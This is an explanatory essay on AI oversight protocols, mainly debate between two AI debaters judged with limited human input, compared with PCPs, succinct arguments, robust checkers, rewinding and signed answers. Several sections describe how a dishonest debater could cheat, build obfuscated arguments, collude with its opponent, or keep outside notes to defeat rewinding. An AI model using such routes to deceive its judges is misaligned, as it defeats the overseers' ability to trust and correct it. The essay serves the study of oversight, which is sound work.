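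For a claim in NP, the original debate can consist of one message, the witness w, and the judge's rules are the checker M. If M fits in a circuit of m gates, the lemma gives

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ m + 3.

The work in a run depends on the size of the *checker*, not on how hard w is to find. Suppose the claim is that some setting of 1,000 true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true, and that a circuit of about a million gates can test one setting. With a witness, the judge reads 23 bits. Without one, Alice could write out a circuit that tries all 2^1000 settings, which has about 2^1020 gates. The judge would still read only about 1,023 bits, but no physical device could hold Alice's transcript.

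Debate query complexity doesn't measure that second saving, because it gives the debaters unlimited time. This omission matters less for claims in NP than for claims in PSPACE. Once Alice has w, she and Bob each evaluate the m gates once, so both honest strategies run in polynomial time. In a longer debate over a PSPACE claim, even choosing the next message may be infeasible.

The measure also leaves out human judgement. Every gate is a logic gate with two inputs, but a question about a contract may take thousands of bits to state. Bob needs 11 bits to name one of the contract's 1,639 entries. If he names the entry for clauses 12 and 31, the judge reads those 11 bits, Alice's one-bit answer and the full text of both clauses, and then asks a person. If each clause has 1,000 characters of 8 bits, the text adds 16,000 bits. The logarithmic bound therefore covers finding the disputed step but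 not judging it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how such questions affect the judge's budget as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the other measure, the number of questions to the human-judgement oracle.

### Who pays in training and in use

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend real people to answer the judge's questions during training. They consider this necessary for assurance because the aim is to train models whose decisions real people would agree with. The total number of human judgements needed for training is then the number per debate times the number of debates.

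The theorems bound the first number but not the second. If training took 100,000 debates, the deterministic protocol would need at most 100,000 human judgements, however long the contracts were. The noisy protocol with K = 1 and the published constants could need 2 trillion. With the wide-margin checker and 3,700 judgements per objection, the limit would be about 370 million.

Training doesn't require the 231 repetitions, however. The debater who argues for the correct answer wins at least 3/5 of the time by playing honestly, so honesty has the higher expected reward even in a single run. The theorems don't establish whether a learning algorithm will find that strategy or how many debates it would need.

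When someone later uses the trained system, Alice and Bob still hold the debate, but nobody consults a person. The user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Each use therefore needs no human labour, but the guarantee is weaker. The soundness theorems assume both an honest Bob and a judge who consults people about his objection. In use, the user relies on Bob alone, and if training has left him careless, a contract that contains a contradiction goes unchallenged.

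Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't specify what the user should do when Bob objects. Discarding the answer takes no human time but lets a mistaken Bob block good contracts. With deterministic judgement, a better option is to send the one disputed step to a person. If Bob objects to 5 per cent of contracts, a firm that checks 1,000 of them needs 50 human judgements, compared with 820,000 to check them all in full. With noisy judgement, an objection again requires thousands or millions of human answers.

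Even when Bob stays silent, noise makes the verdict of a single run random, and a run with two honest debaters can still reject a valid witness almost a third of the time. The user can repeat the run and take the majority verdict, which adds work only for the computers. For a million-step check with K = 1, 231 runs at the published sample sizes require each debater to simulate about 18 quadrillion judgements.

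## Could the judge check the witness without an opponent?

The simplest alternative to a debate is to run the whole checker M on Alice's witness. For the 40-clause contract, this takes 820 human judgements, or about 14 hours at one minute each. A client about to sign a contract worth millions might pay for that, but a developer grading 100,000 contracts during training would need 82 million judgements.

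If M never consults a person, a computer can often do the full check, in which case a debate adds little. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) lists problems whose witnesses take work to find but almost no time to check. One is whether a network contains t points that are all joined to one another. For example, there are about 8.3 trillion ways to pick five people out of 1,000, but a computer can confirm that five named people all know each other by looking up ten pairs.

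Formal proofs are similar. The Lean proof of Theorem 6.2 is a witness for the theorem's formal statement, and Lean checks every line, so Bob doesn't need to look for errors in the proof. People still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

### Checking at random

Suppose the judge checks only 82 of the 820 answers about the contract, picking them at random after Alice has written them all down. If the only wrong answer is entry 433, about clauses 12 and 31, the judge finds it 10 per cent of the time. To find it 90 per cent of the time, the judge has to check 738 answers. With an honest Bob, one check is enough, because he has already searched for the error.

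Random checks work much better when there are many errors. If 41 of the 820 answers are wrong, 82 checks find at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time.

During training, a heavy penalty could make even rare checks a deterrent. If Alice gains 1 when the judge accepts a false claim and loses more than 9 when the judge catches her, a 10 per cent chance of being caught makes lying unprofitable. But the judge still accepts nine out of ten of the false claims she does make.

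### Spreading one error across the whole proof

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) gets around this by having Alice encode her witness and transcript so that a single false step affects almost the whole text. A judge who looks in a few random places will then probably notice. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, covers every claim whose witness a computer can check in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise it as saying that the judge can test the encoded solution by reading only three random bits. Each test catches a false proof with some fixed probability, and the judge can repeat it to be more certain.

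Polynomials show how one error can spread. Each of the last 819 steps of the contract's transcript combines two bits into one, which is 1 only if both are 1. If step i has inputs a_i and b_i and output c_i, the rule is c_i = a_i × b_i. Alice finds polynomials A, B and C, each of degree at most 818, with A(i) = a_i, B(i) = b_i and C(i) = c_i for every i from 1 to 819. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003, so each polynomial has a table of 1,000,003 values.

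Every step is right exactly when A(X)B(X) − C(X) is zero at X = 1, 2, …, 819. This happens exactly when that polynomial is a multiple of Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − 819). Alice adds a table for the quotient H, and the judge picks a random r and tests whether

A(r)B(r) − C(r) = H(r)Z(r).

If even one step is wrong, there is no such quotient. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree at most 1,636, so they agree for at most 1,636 values of r. The judge reads four numbers and catches the error with probability above 99.8 per cent. Checking four random steps would catch a single wrong step about 0.5 per cent of the time.

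A complete construction needs more than this one test, because Alice might fill her tables with numbers that don't come from low-degree polynomials, or give a step inputs that don't match the earlier results it is supposed to use.

### A proof too long to send

Alice's four tables hold about 4 million numbers for a check of 819 steps. She can't send them all to a judge with little time. The judge can't just ask her for the four values at r either, since she could make up numbers that satisfy the equation.

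*Succinct arguments* solve this problem. In a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, Alice first compresses the encoded proof with a *hash tree*. She hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. She sends the root to the judge, who then asks for a few random entries. With each entry, Alice sends the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, about 22 for 4 million entries, and the judge recomputes the root. The root commits her to one text, as the written transcript does in a debate, because to change an entry after sending the root she would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a good hash function.

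Silvio Micali later removed the back-and-forth by using a hash to generate the judge's random choices. Chen and colleagues note that protocols descended from this work are already widely used.

An "argument" gives a weaker guarantee than a "proof". Goldreich explains that a proof system has to withstand cheats with unlimited computing power, while an argument only has to withstand cheats with feasible computing power, and so relies on an unproven assumption about what is infeasible. Honest Alice needs only polynomial time if she already has a witness. Kilian's protocol also shows that she *knows* one, in the sense that someone who could restart her from a saved state and question her repeatedly could extract it. So for claims in NP, Alice can convince the judge by herself, and the judge never has to read all of w.

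### Why human judgement breaks these methods

PCPs and succinct arguments need M as explicit code, because they turn its steps into equations. In the contract example, only the 819 tally steps can be written this way. The other 820 steps are human answers, so if Alice writes yes for clauses 12 and 31, the equations still hold whether or not those answers are correct.

To include the human answers in the algebra, the judge would have to evaluate human judgement at a random r, as the test above evaluates A. People can judge clause 12 or clause 13, but the polynomial through all the questions gives a meaningless string at most values of r. Even if people answered such strings, there is no reason to expect their answers to lie on a low-degree polynomial.

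A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when everyone involved can consult an arbitrary black-box oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem doesn't relativise, citing 1994 work by Chang and colleagues and by Fortnow. IP = PSPACE, whose proof also uses polynomials, doesn't relativise either. By this theorem, one prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE.

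Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is because overseers can ask people questions but can't write a person down as a circuit, let alone extend that circuit to algebraic inputs. The requirement is a rule of thumb, and a method that exploited some known structure in human judgement could be an exception. Debate relativises because Bob names a step and the judge asks the actual question at that step.

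The contract shows why no cleverer encoding could make a single prover enough. Suppose people would answer yes to all 820 questions, and honest Alice always convinces a judge who asks at most 82 of them. Some question then has at most a 10 per cent chance of being asked. Now suppose people would answer no to that question. A dishonest Alice can send exactly the messages she would have sent if the answer were yes. The judge can notice the difference only by asking that question, and so accepts the bad contract at least 90 per cent of the time. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because Alice can run the honest program with one answer changed, without breaking any cryptography.

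*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are chosen at random and then fixed. No succinct argument can verify all computations that query such an oracle, even if the argument is interactive and only has to withstand computationally feasible cheating.

The problem remains even when Alice has a witness. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a table with 2^m rows and m columns of random bits, which anyone can read by querying the oracle. Alice claims that some row is all zeros, and her witness is the label of that row. When m is large, about 37 per cent of such tables have no all-zero row. Alice can then cheat by picking any row and behaving as though it were all zeros, and the judge can catch her only by reading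 bits in that row.

Human judgement is less random than this oracle, so these theorems don't rule out shortcuts for particular kinds of question. But they do mean a judge without an opponent has to assume something about the checker or the oracle.

### The objection to relying on Bob

Chen and colleagues look for such assumptions because they distrust the ones behind debate. They say debate needs two models with the right incentives and the same computational abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

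The objection about equal abilities has less force against doubly-efficient debate than against the 2018 version. Honest Bob needs only polynomial time, so he doesn't have to match Alice's computing power, but he must predict what people would say about her witness. If he can't tell that people would find clauses 12 and 31 contradictory, he will miss the error, however much computing power he has.

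The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer. Bob doesn't need a good character, since the game rewards him for finding Alice's mistakes. But training may not make him good at finding them, and if he and Alice are copies of one model, they may miss the same mistakes or learn not to point out each other's errors.

### Checkers that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues' main protocols replace Bob with an assumption about M. Chen and colleagues call a checker *ε-robust* if its verdict stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. This differs from the Lipschitz condition for noisy judgement, which limits the effect of small shifts in every answer.

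Their most efficient protocol for robust checkers combines a succinct argument with spot checks:

1. The judge sends Alice a random key for the hash function and the settings for Kilian's protocol.
2. Alice runs M, writes down every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over this list.
3. She uses Kilian's protocol to prove that she knows a list which matches the root, contains exactly the questions M would ask given those answers, and makes M accept.
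4. The judge picks 2/ε random places in the list. Alice reveals the questions and answers there, and the judge puts each question to the oracle.
5. The judge accepts if every check succeeds.

Step 3 covers all the ordinary computation, so unless Alice breaks the cryptography, which has a negligible chance of happening, she can cheat only by recording false oracle answers. If her claim is false, robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the answers are false in any list that makes M accept. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all the false answers is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues state the total error loosely as 1/2, and the judge can reduce the error with more checks.

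Suppose a checker asks 80,200 questions and can reach a wrong verdict only if more than 5 per cent of the answers are wrong. The judge then needs 40 checks, or 90 to bring the sampling error below 1 per cent. The judge would need just as many checks for 80 million questions.

If all the questions are known in advance and M only counts the yeses, the judge could estimate the count without Alice by asking people a random sample of the questions. Alice is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when M does a long calculation with the results. In the first case, a false answer may change many later questions. The definition of robustness allows for this by counting only the false answer itself, provided Alice answers the new questions correctly.

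Their oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so the theorem doesn't cover noisy judgement. If a random person agrees with Alice's honest answers 99 per cent of the time, then about a third of the time at least one of 40 checks will fail and the judge will reject a true claim. The judge could allow a few failures, but the proof would then need new error bounds. Debate already has a theorem for noisy judgement, although it requires enormous samples.

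### Where the witness goes

Chen and colleagues' theorems concern an input x that the judge already has, and the only witness in their protocols is the list of questions and answers. In the contract example, Alice claims that *some* contract meets the client's brief. The easiest way to fit this claim into their model is to have Alice send the contract and count it as part of the input. The judge's computer then has to read the whole contract, whereas a debate judge reads only two clauses. This adds no human work, since people still see only the sampled questions.

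Alice could also keep the contract to herself and use Kilian's protocol to prove that she knows both a contract and a list of answers that make M accept. Chen and colleagues don't state a theorem for this version, but their soundness argument seems to carry over. If no contract meets the brief and M is robust for every contract, more than a fraction ε of the answers on her list must be false, whichever contract she uses.

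Robustness, like the Lipschitz bound, must therefore hold for every witness Alice might choose. M fails this condition for any useful ε, since one false answer out of 820 can hide a contradiction.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. This doesn't work when one flaw decides the verdict. With five votes on each of the 820 questions, Alice has to record 4,100 answers, and she can hide the contradiction by falsifying three of them. The checker tolerates only two wrong answers, so ε is 1/2,050 and the judge needs 4,100 checks, as many as it would take to check every answer. Adding more votes hardly helps, because Alice only has to falsify a bare majority of the votes on one question, or about 1 in 1,640 of the total.

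Redundancy would help if the questions overlapped so much that one contradiction spoiled many answers. If 100 people each read the whole contract, most of them might notice the conflict, but each would be doing the long check the judge wanted to avoid. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

### Oracles with a known structure

M doesn't have to be robust if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. For this case, Chen and colleagues give a protocol in which the judge asks the oracle only one question. Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is M's question i and F(i) is the answer to it. She proves that M accepts with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random point u, and Alice reveals G(u) and F(u). The judge asks the oracle about G(u) and accepts if the answer is F(u).

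If even one of her recorded answers is false, F(X) and O(G(X)) are different polynomials and agree at only a small fraction of points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 20 and 2^128 points to choose from, they agree at a random point u with probability below 10^(−31). As with the PCP, a single error affects almost every point, and here this also holds for errors in the oracle's answers.

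This could work for a database, since a standard construction extends any table of bits to a low-degree polynomial, but someone still has to evaluate that polynomial reliably when the judge asks. This approach doesn't work for people judging clauses, because G(u) is almost never a question that a person could understand. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

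### Rewinding Alice

The hash tree stops Alice from adjusting her answers to suit the judge's questions. Guan and colleagues get the same effect without cryptography, because the judge controls the computer Alice runs on. After Alice works out her long encoded proof, but without her sending it, the judge saves her state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. She can't remember the earlier questions, so her answers are no better than if she had written the whole proof down in advance. Cross-examination uses separate copies of a debater for the same purpose.

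This protocol also requires a robust checker and about 1/ε questions to the oracle. After a one-time preparation for each checker, the judge's time is nearly linear in the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. In Chen and colleagues' versions without cryptography, the judge's time also depends on the size and depth of the circuit. Rewinding works even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI systems may weaken cryptography. They cite recent results, discovered by AI and still under review, that would give a faster attack on elliptic-curve codes.

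They tested the protocol on circuits with between 256 and about 67 million oracle gates. The oracle was an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge made a median of about 76 queries with an error probability of 2^(−40), and was faster than direct evaluation for circuits above about seven million gates. At the largest size, it took an eighth of the time.

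The test shows that the protocol runs, but cheating was much easier to detect in its circuits than in most real checks. If the 76 queries are independent random draws, they give an error of 2^(−40) only when a cheating Alice has to falsify at least about 31 per cent of the answers. In the contract, she has to falsify only about 0.1 per cent.

Rewinding also fails if Alice can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset, as Guan and colleagues stress. A model that can write to a file or send messages over a network could keep a record of the earlier questions.

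### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues keep a single prover and remove the need for robustness by having the oracle sign its answers. Nobody else can forge these digital signatures, and a computer can check them without asking the questions again. The check is then ordinary code, so Alice can use a succinct argument to prove that M accepts and that every answer has a valid signature. She can do this without revealing her witness, which might be a patient's medical records.

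This saves the judge time but doesn't reduce human labour, because someone has to give and sign all 820 judgements before Alice can prove anything about the contract. The method suits databases and automatic instruments, which produce answers with little human labour, and cases where many people want to verify the same result. The judge also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key safe.

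### What the judge has to rely on

The table compares these methods for a checker that asks N questions, with human judgement treated as deterministic.

| Method | Questions to the oracle | What the judge relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Full check | N | The checker alone |
| Succinct argument | None | A checker that is entirely code, and a secure hash function |
| Chen and colleagues, robust checker | About 2/ε | A checker that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, and a secure hash function |
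| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | 1 | An oracle with a known algebraic structure, and secure cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues | Proportional to 1/ε | A checker that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, and an Alice with no memory outside her saved state |
| Chiesa and colleagues | N, all signed | An honest signer, and secure cryptography |
| Debate | At most 1 | A Bob who finds and reports the error |

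All of them require an agreed checker. Chen and colleagues say that verifying tasks for which people can't describe the check at all is an open problem.

Debate is the only method in the table that saves human judgements when a single contradiction can ruin the contract, but it requires the judge to trust Bob. If the checker is robust, the judge can do without Bob by asking a few dozen questions instead of one, which seems worthwhile if there is any serious doubt about him.

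A judge can also hold a debate and then make random checks, accepting only if Alice survives both. With a robust checker, soundness then holds even if Bob colludes with her. For the contract, the random checks mainly test Bob over time. If he lets one bad contract through, 82 checks have a 10 per cent chance of exposing him. If he lets 20 through, 82 checks on each have about an 88 per cent chance of exposing him at least once.

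## What if the full check of the witness is too long to write out?

In the basic protocol, Alice writes out the checker's whole run before Bob names a wrong step. The theorem therefore covers only checks that people could carry out in full, given enough time, and that are short enough for Alice to write down. She can easily write out the contract's 1,639 entries. But an AI system may correctly predict that a clause will hold up in court because it has learned from millions of court decisions, and an explanation that a layperson could follow step by step might be almost as long as those decisions.

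*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies the extended Church–Turing thesis to this problem. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a human-checkable version of the reasoning should be at most polynomially longer. This doesn't help much in practice. If the system takes a million steps and the human-checkable version takes the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion entries.

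### A second oracle for the AI's shortcuts

To study such cases, the post adds a second oracle to the model. The oracle O still stands for human judgement. The new oracle, D, stands for what the debaters have learned to answer directly, and it replies yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that O can, and some that people can't judge. An agreed program can replace any question to D with a longer series of steps that people can judge.

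Suppose the checker takes T steps, each of which may consult D, and the program needs T human-checkable steps to justify each of D's answers. A full human-checkable transcript then has about T² steps. A *recursive debate* would expand only the answer in dispute:

1. Alice writes the T steps of the checker's run, with D's answers.
2. Bob names a step that he claims is wrong.
3. If that step relies on D, Alice writes out the T steps that justify D's answer.
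4. Bob names a wrong step in the justification, and the judge checks it with at most one question to O.

Alice writes 2T steps instead of T². If T is 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million. If the justifications themselves rely on shortcuts, the debate can continue in the same way, and d levels take about dT steps instead of T^d.

### Obfuscated arguments

The recursive protocol fails because Bob may be unable to tell which step is wrong. In the basic protocol, he can run every step himself. In the recursive protocol, D may reply "I don't know" to some questions, and Alice can write yes or no anyway.

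Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A fast test shows that N is composite, so both debaters know this, but neither can find the factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 intervals and states, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these statements is false. If Bob could reliably tell which one, he could divide that interval again, and repeating this would soon factor N. Since he can't, he has to guess, and he picks a true statement 999 times out of 1,000. Alice can defend that statement honestly to the end, so she wins.

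Bob could avoid guessing if Alice expanded every interval, but that brings back the T² steps that the recursion was meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the few flawed ones. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions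 to support almost anything.

Ruling out long arguments would also rule out many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano give two honest argument trees for physics questions, and in each, less than half of the tree has about 30 nodes. The judge often has to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single node to favour the honest side, which they think is probably unreasonable. An honest Bob says that an obfuscated argument must contain an error but he can't find it, and a dishonest Bob can say the same of a correct argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge examines turns out to be correct.

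Earlier researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would be likely to reveal a flaw. The argument must either be small or be robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong. Later protocols turned this robustness condition into a theorem.

### Questions with planted answers

The post on oracles first considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own to get N′. He then asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether N′ has a factor in an interval that he knows contains one. If the copy says no, as Alice did for every interval of N, Bob can switch the debate to N′. Because he knows the factor, he can narrow the false statement down to a number that the judge can test with one division. This kind of question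 is called a *trapdoor question*, because Bob has a secret way of answering it.

Trapdoor questions work only if Bob can produce them along with their answers and Alice can't tell them from the usual questions. If Bob's primes were noticeably smaller than usual, Alice could say "I don't know" about his numbers and keep bluffing about the others.

Hash functions provide a counterexample. Suppose the problem is, given a string x, to find a string w such that the hash of x and w together is a fixed target, say 256 zeros. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find even one pair x and w that works, so Bob can't create an example with a known answer.

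If the target is part of the question, he can choose x and w at random and use their hash as the target, just as Alice could publish the hash of a preimage she already had. Nobody who sees only x and the target can feasibly tell that he chose w before the target.

This suggests another method, in which Bob picks a problem and a proposed answer at random and, if the answer fails, reverses the condition so that it succeeds. The drawback is that reversing a condition can make a problem much harder. A computer can quickly decide whether a map has a route of at most a given length between two towns. Deciding whether it has a *longer* route that visits no town twice is NP-hard, so we shouldn't expect an honest Alice to be able to do it.

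A reader of the post pointed out that Alice might also answer "I don't know" to every trapdoor question. The reply was that this would count against her only if the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew a useful way to formalise this similarity.

### Estimating where the error is

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in June of that year that no longer requires Bob to find the error. He only has to give reasonable probabilities. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* starts with Alice's answer to the main question and Bob's probability that the main claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

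1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
3. A random draw selects one combination according to these probabilities, and an agreed rule combines the answers into a conclusion of 0 or 1.
4. If Alice said "too low", she gains the conclusion minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the opposite amount. Either number can be negative, and Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.
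5. Alice chooses one sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person's answer replaces the random draw. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round, so the person's answer counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer.

In this protocol, Alice never has to write out a complete witness. When the debate turns to part of the proof, a copy of Alice that knows nothing about the debate supplies that part. Her answers must therefore fit one consistent proof, as in the colouring problem with a trillion points.

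The factoring trick no longer benefits Alice. Suppose she divides the range up to √N into ten intervals. Bob gives a probability of 0 that N is prime and says that exactly one interval contains a factor, with a 10 per cent chance for each. This agrees with his opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. She then picks an interval, for which his probability of "no factor" is 0.9. If a person could settle the question at this point and Alice said his estimate was too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

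The general *soundness* theorem concerns averages over many questions. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

P[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where d is the depth of the recursion and η is an error term that Bob can reduce with more computation. This holds even if Alice's sub-claims are impossible for either debater to answer.

*Completeness* also requires that honest Alice be able to answer every sub-claim in her argument and that the argument be *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. If each of these conditions holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, then for all but at most a fraction 2γ, Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing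 power.

The contract shows why stability is needed. Suppose that all 820 judgements about a good contract are yes, ρ is 4, and the recursion has one level. An honest Bob would let Alice earn 1/16. A dishonest Bob says that the contract certainly fails because exactly one of the 820 answers is no, and that each is equally likely to be the no. His estimates are consistent, and each differs from the truth by only 1/820. Alice knows that he is wrong, but she can earn only 1/820 by proving it. Her honest argument earns her almost as little as the false claim about N.

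The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments by giving little reward to any argument that depends on many delicate steps, whether it is true or false. This protects the judge from false claims, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling the true arguments from the false ones.

### What Bob has to compute

A second theorem combines the two guarantees. Suppose honest Alice can almost always give stable arguments whose sub-claims she can answer, and η is set to ε/ρ^(d+1). Then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium* with her as leader, meaning that she fixes her strategy first and Bob responds to it. If ε is 1 per cent, she answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly.

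Bob's response needs a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where q is the number of sub-claims per round, n is the length of the question, and each gate may consult Alice. If ρ is 4, d is 3 and ε is 1 per cent, then 1/η² is about 655 million. If q is 10, then 2^(3q) is about a billion. These two factors alone multiply to about 7 × 10^17. The formula is an upper bound, and Bob might need much less in practice, but it keeps his effort comparable to Alice's only if q, ρ and d are small.

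The proof shows that this strategy exists for Bob, but gives no practical way to find it. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeatedly correcting errors that Alice could detect, which requires knowing the right answers. For training, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

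### How easily can a few errors flip the conclusion?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) covers the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Its central quantity measures how hard it is to find a few decisive errors among Alice's sub-answers.

Suppose Alice gives answers z = (z₁, …, z_q) to q sub-claims, and an agreed rule f combines them into a conclusion. A *sensitive block* is a set B of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. The *fractional block sensitivity* of f at z, written ρ here, is the solution of a *linear program*, a problem of making a weighted sum as large or small as possible within linear limits. The program gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0 and asks for

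the largest Σ_B w_B such that, for every i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

ρ is high when many blocks overlap very little, because they can all have a large weight. An error could then be in any of many separate places. ρ is low when every sensitive block contains a large share of the answers, because the blocks then overlap heavily.

Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each answer i a weight t_i ≥ 0 and asks for

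the smallest Σ_i t_i such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

These weights tell Bob where to look.

Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. The majority changes only if at least 17 of these 66 answers are wrong, leaving 49 or fewer. Giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 makes every sensitive block weigh at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the first program, dividing the weight equally among all sets of 17 papers from the 66 gives the same total, so 66/17 is optimal.

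If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error changes the conclusion. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to change the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 papers must support the claim, and all do | 1 | 99 |
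| All 820 judgements about the contract must be yes, and all are | 1 | 820 |
| The contract fails because clauses 12 and 31 conflict | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, ρ is as low as 1 because Bob knows which answer to challenge. It is therefore easy to show that an "all must hold" check fails, but showing that it succeeds has a sensitivity equal to the number of conditions.

This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. Suppose Bob reverses each sensitive block B with probability ε·w_B. Then the limits on the weights ensure that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, while the conclusion is wrong with probability ερ. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

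### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

Alice begins by answering the main question. At each of d levels, she splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers them all. She loses immediately if her answers don't lead to the conclusion she claimed. Bob solves the dual program, and if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she also loses. Otherwise he picks sub-claim i with probability

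p_i = t_i / Σ_j t_j,

and the debate continues about that sub-claim. At the bottom, a person answers the last question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument that stays within the limit and can answer every sub-claim in it.

Now suppose her main answer is false. Let B be the set of her sub-answers at the first level that are wrong. B can't be empty, because correct sub-answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Correcting all the answers in B would change the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block and its weights t_i add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend a false sub-claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the person at the bottom finds a false answer with probability at least

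(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

Bob doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. In the example with 66 papers, he picks one of the 66 answers at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a wrong one.

The weights matter more when some answers are more important than others. Suppose a contract is enforceable only if its choice-of-law clause is valid and most of 99 precedents support it. Alice says the clause is valid and 66 precedents are favourable. The clause gets a weight of 1 and each favourable precedent gets 1/17, so ρ is about 4.9. Bob checks the clause about 20 per cent of the time and each favourable precedent about 1.2 per cent of the time. The robust checkers of Chen and colleagues use uniform checks, which correspond to the special case where every answer has the same weight. They don't cover this argument well, because one false answer about the clause is enough to change the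 verdict, and a judge who sampled answers uniformly would rarely find it.

### Three levels of evidence

Suppose each of the 99 papers depends on 99 pieces of evidence and each of those on 99 further observations, with a two-thirds majority in favour at every level. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 observations at the bottom. With ρ set to 4, Bob catches a false claim in one run with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Over 293 runs, the probability that he catches it at least once is above 99 per cent. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim.

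The basic protocol would need only one human judgement to settle the same dispute, compared with 293 for the new protocol. But Alice would have to write out all 970,299 observations, and Bob would have to check them. With the new protocol, Alice answers 297 sub-claims in each run, so it mainly saves the debaters' effort. This saving depends on Alice already knowing the answers, because if she has to examine the evidence below each paper to find out whether it is correct, she must do most of the work the protocol was meant to avoid.

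The figures also depend on deterministic judgement. If a person agrees with Alice's correct answers only 99 per cent of the time, Alice has about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of 293 runs, so each answer would again need a majority vote.

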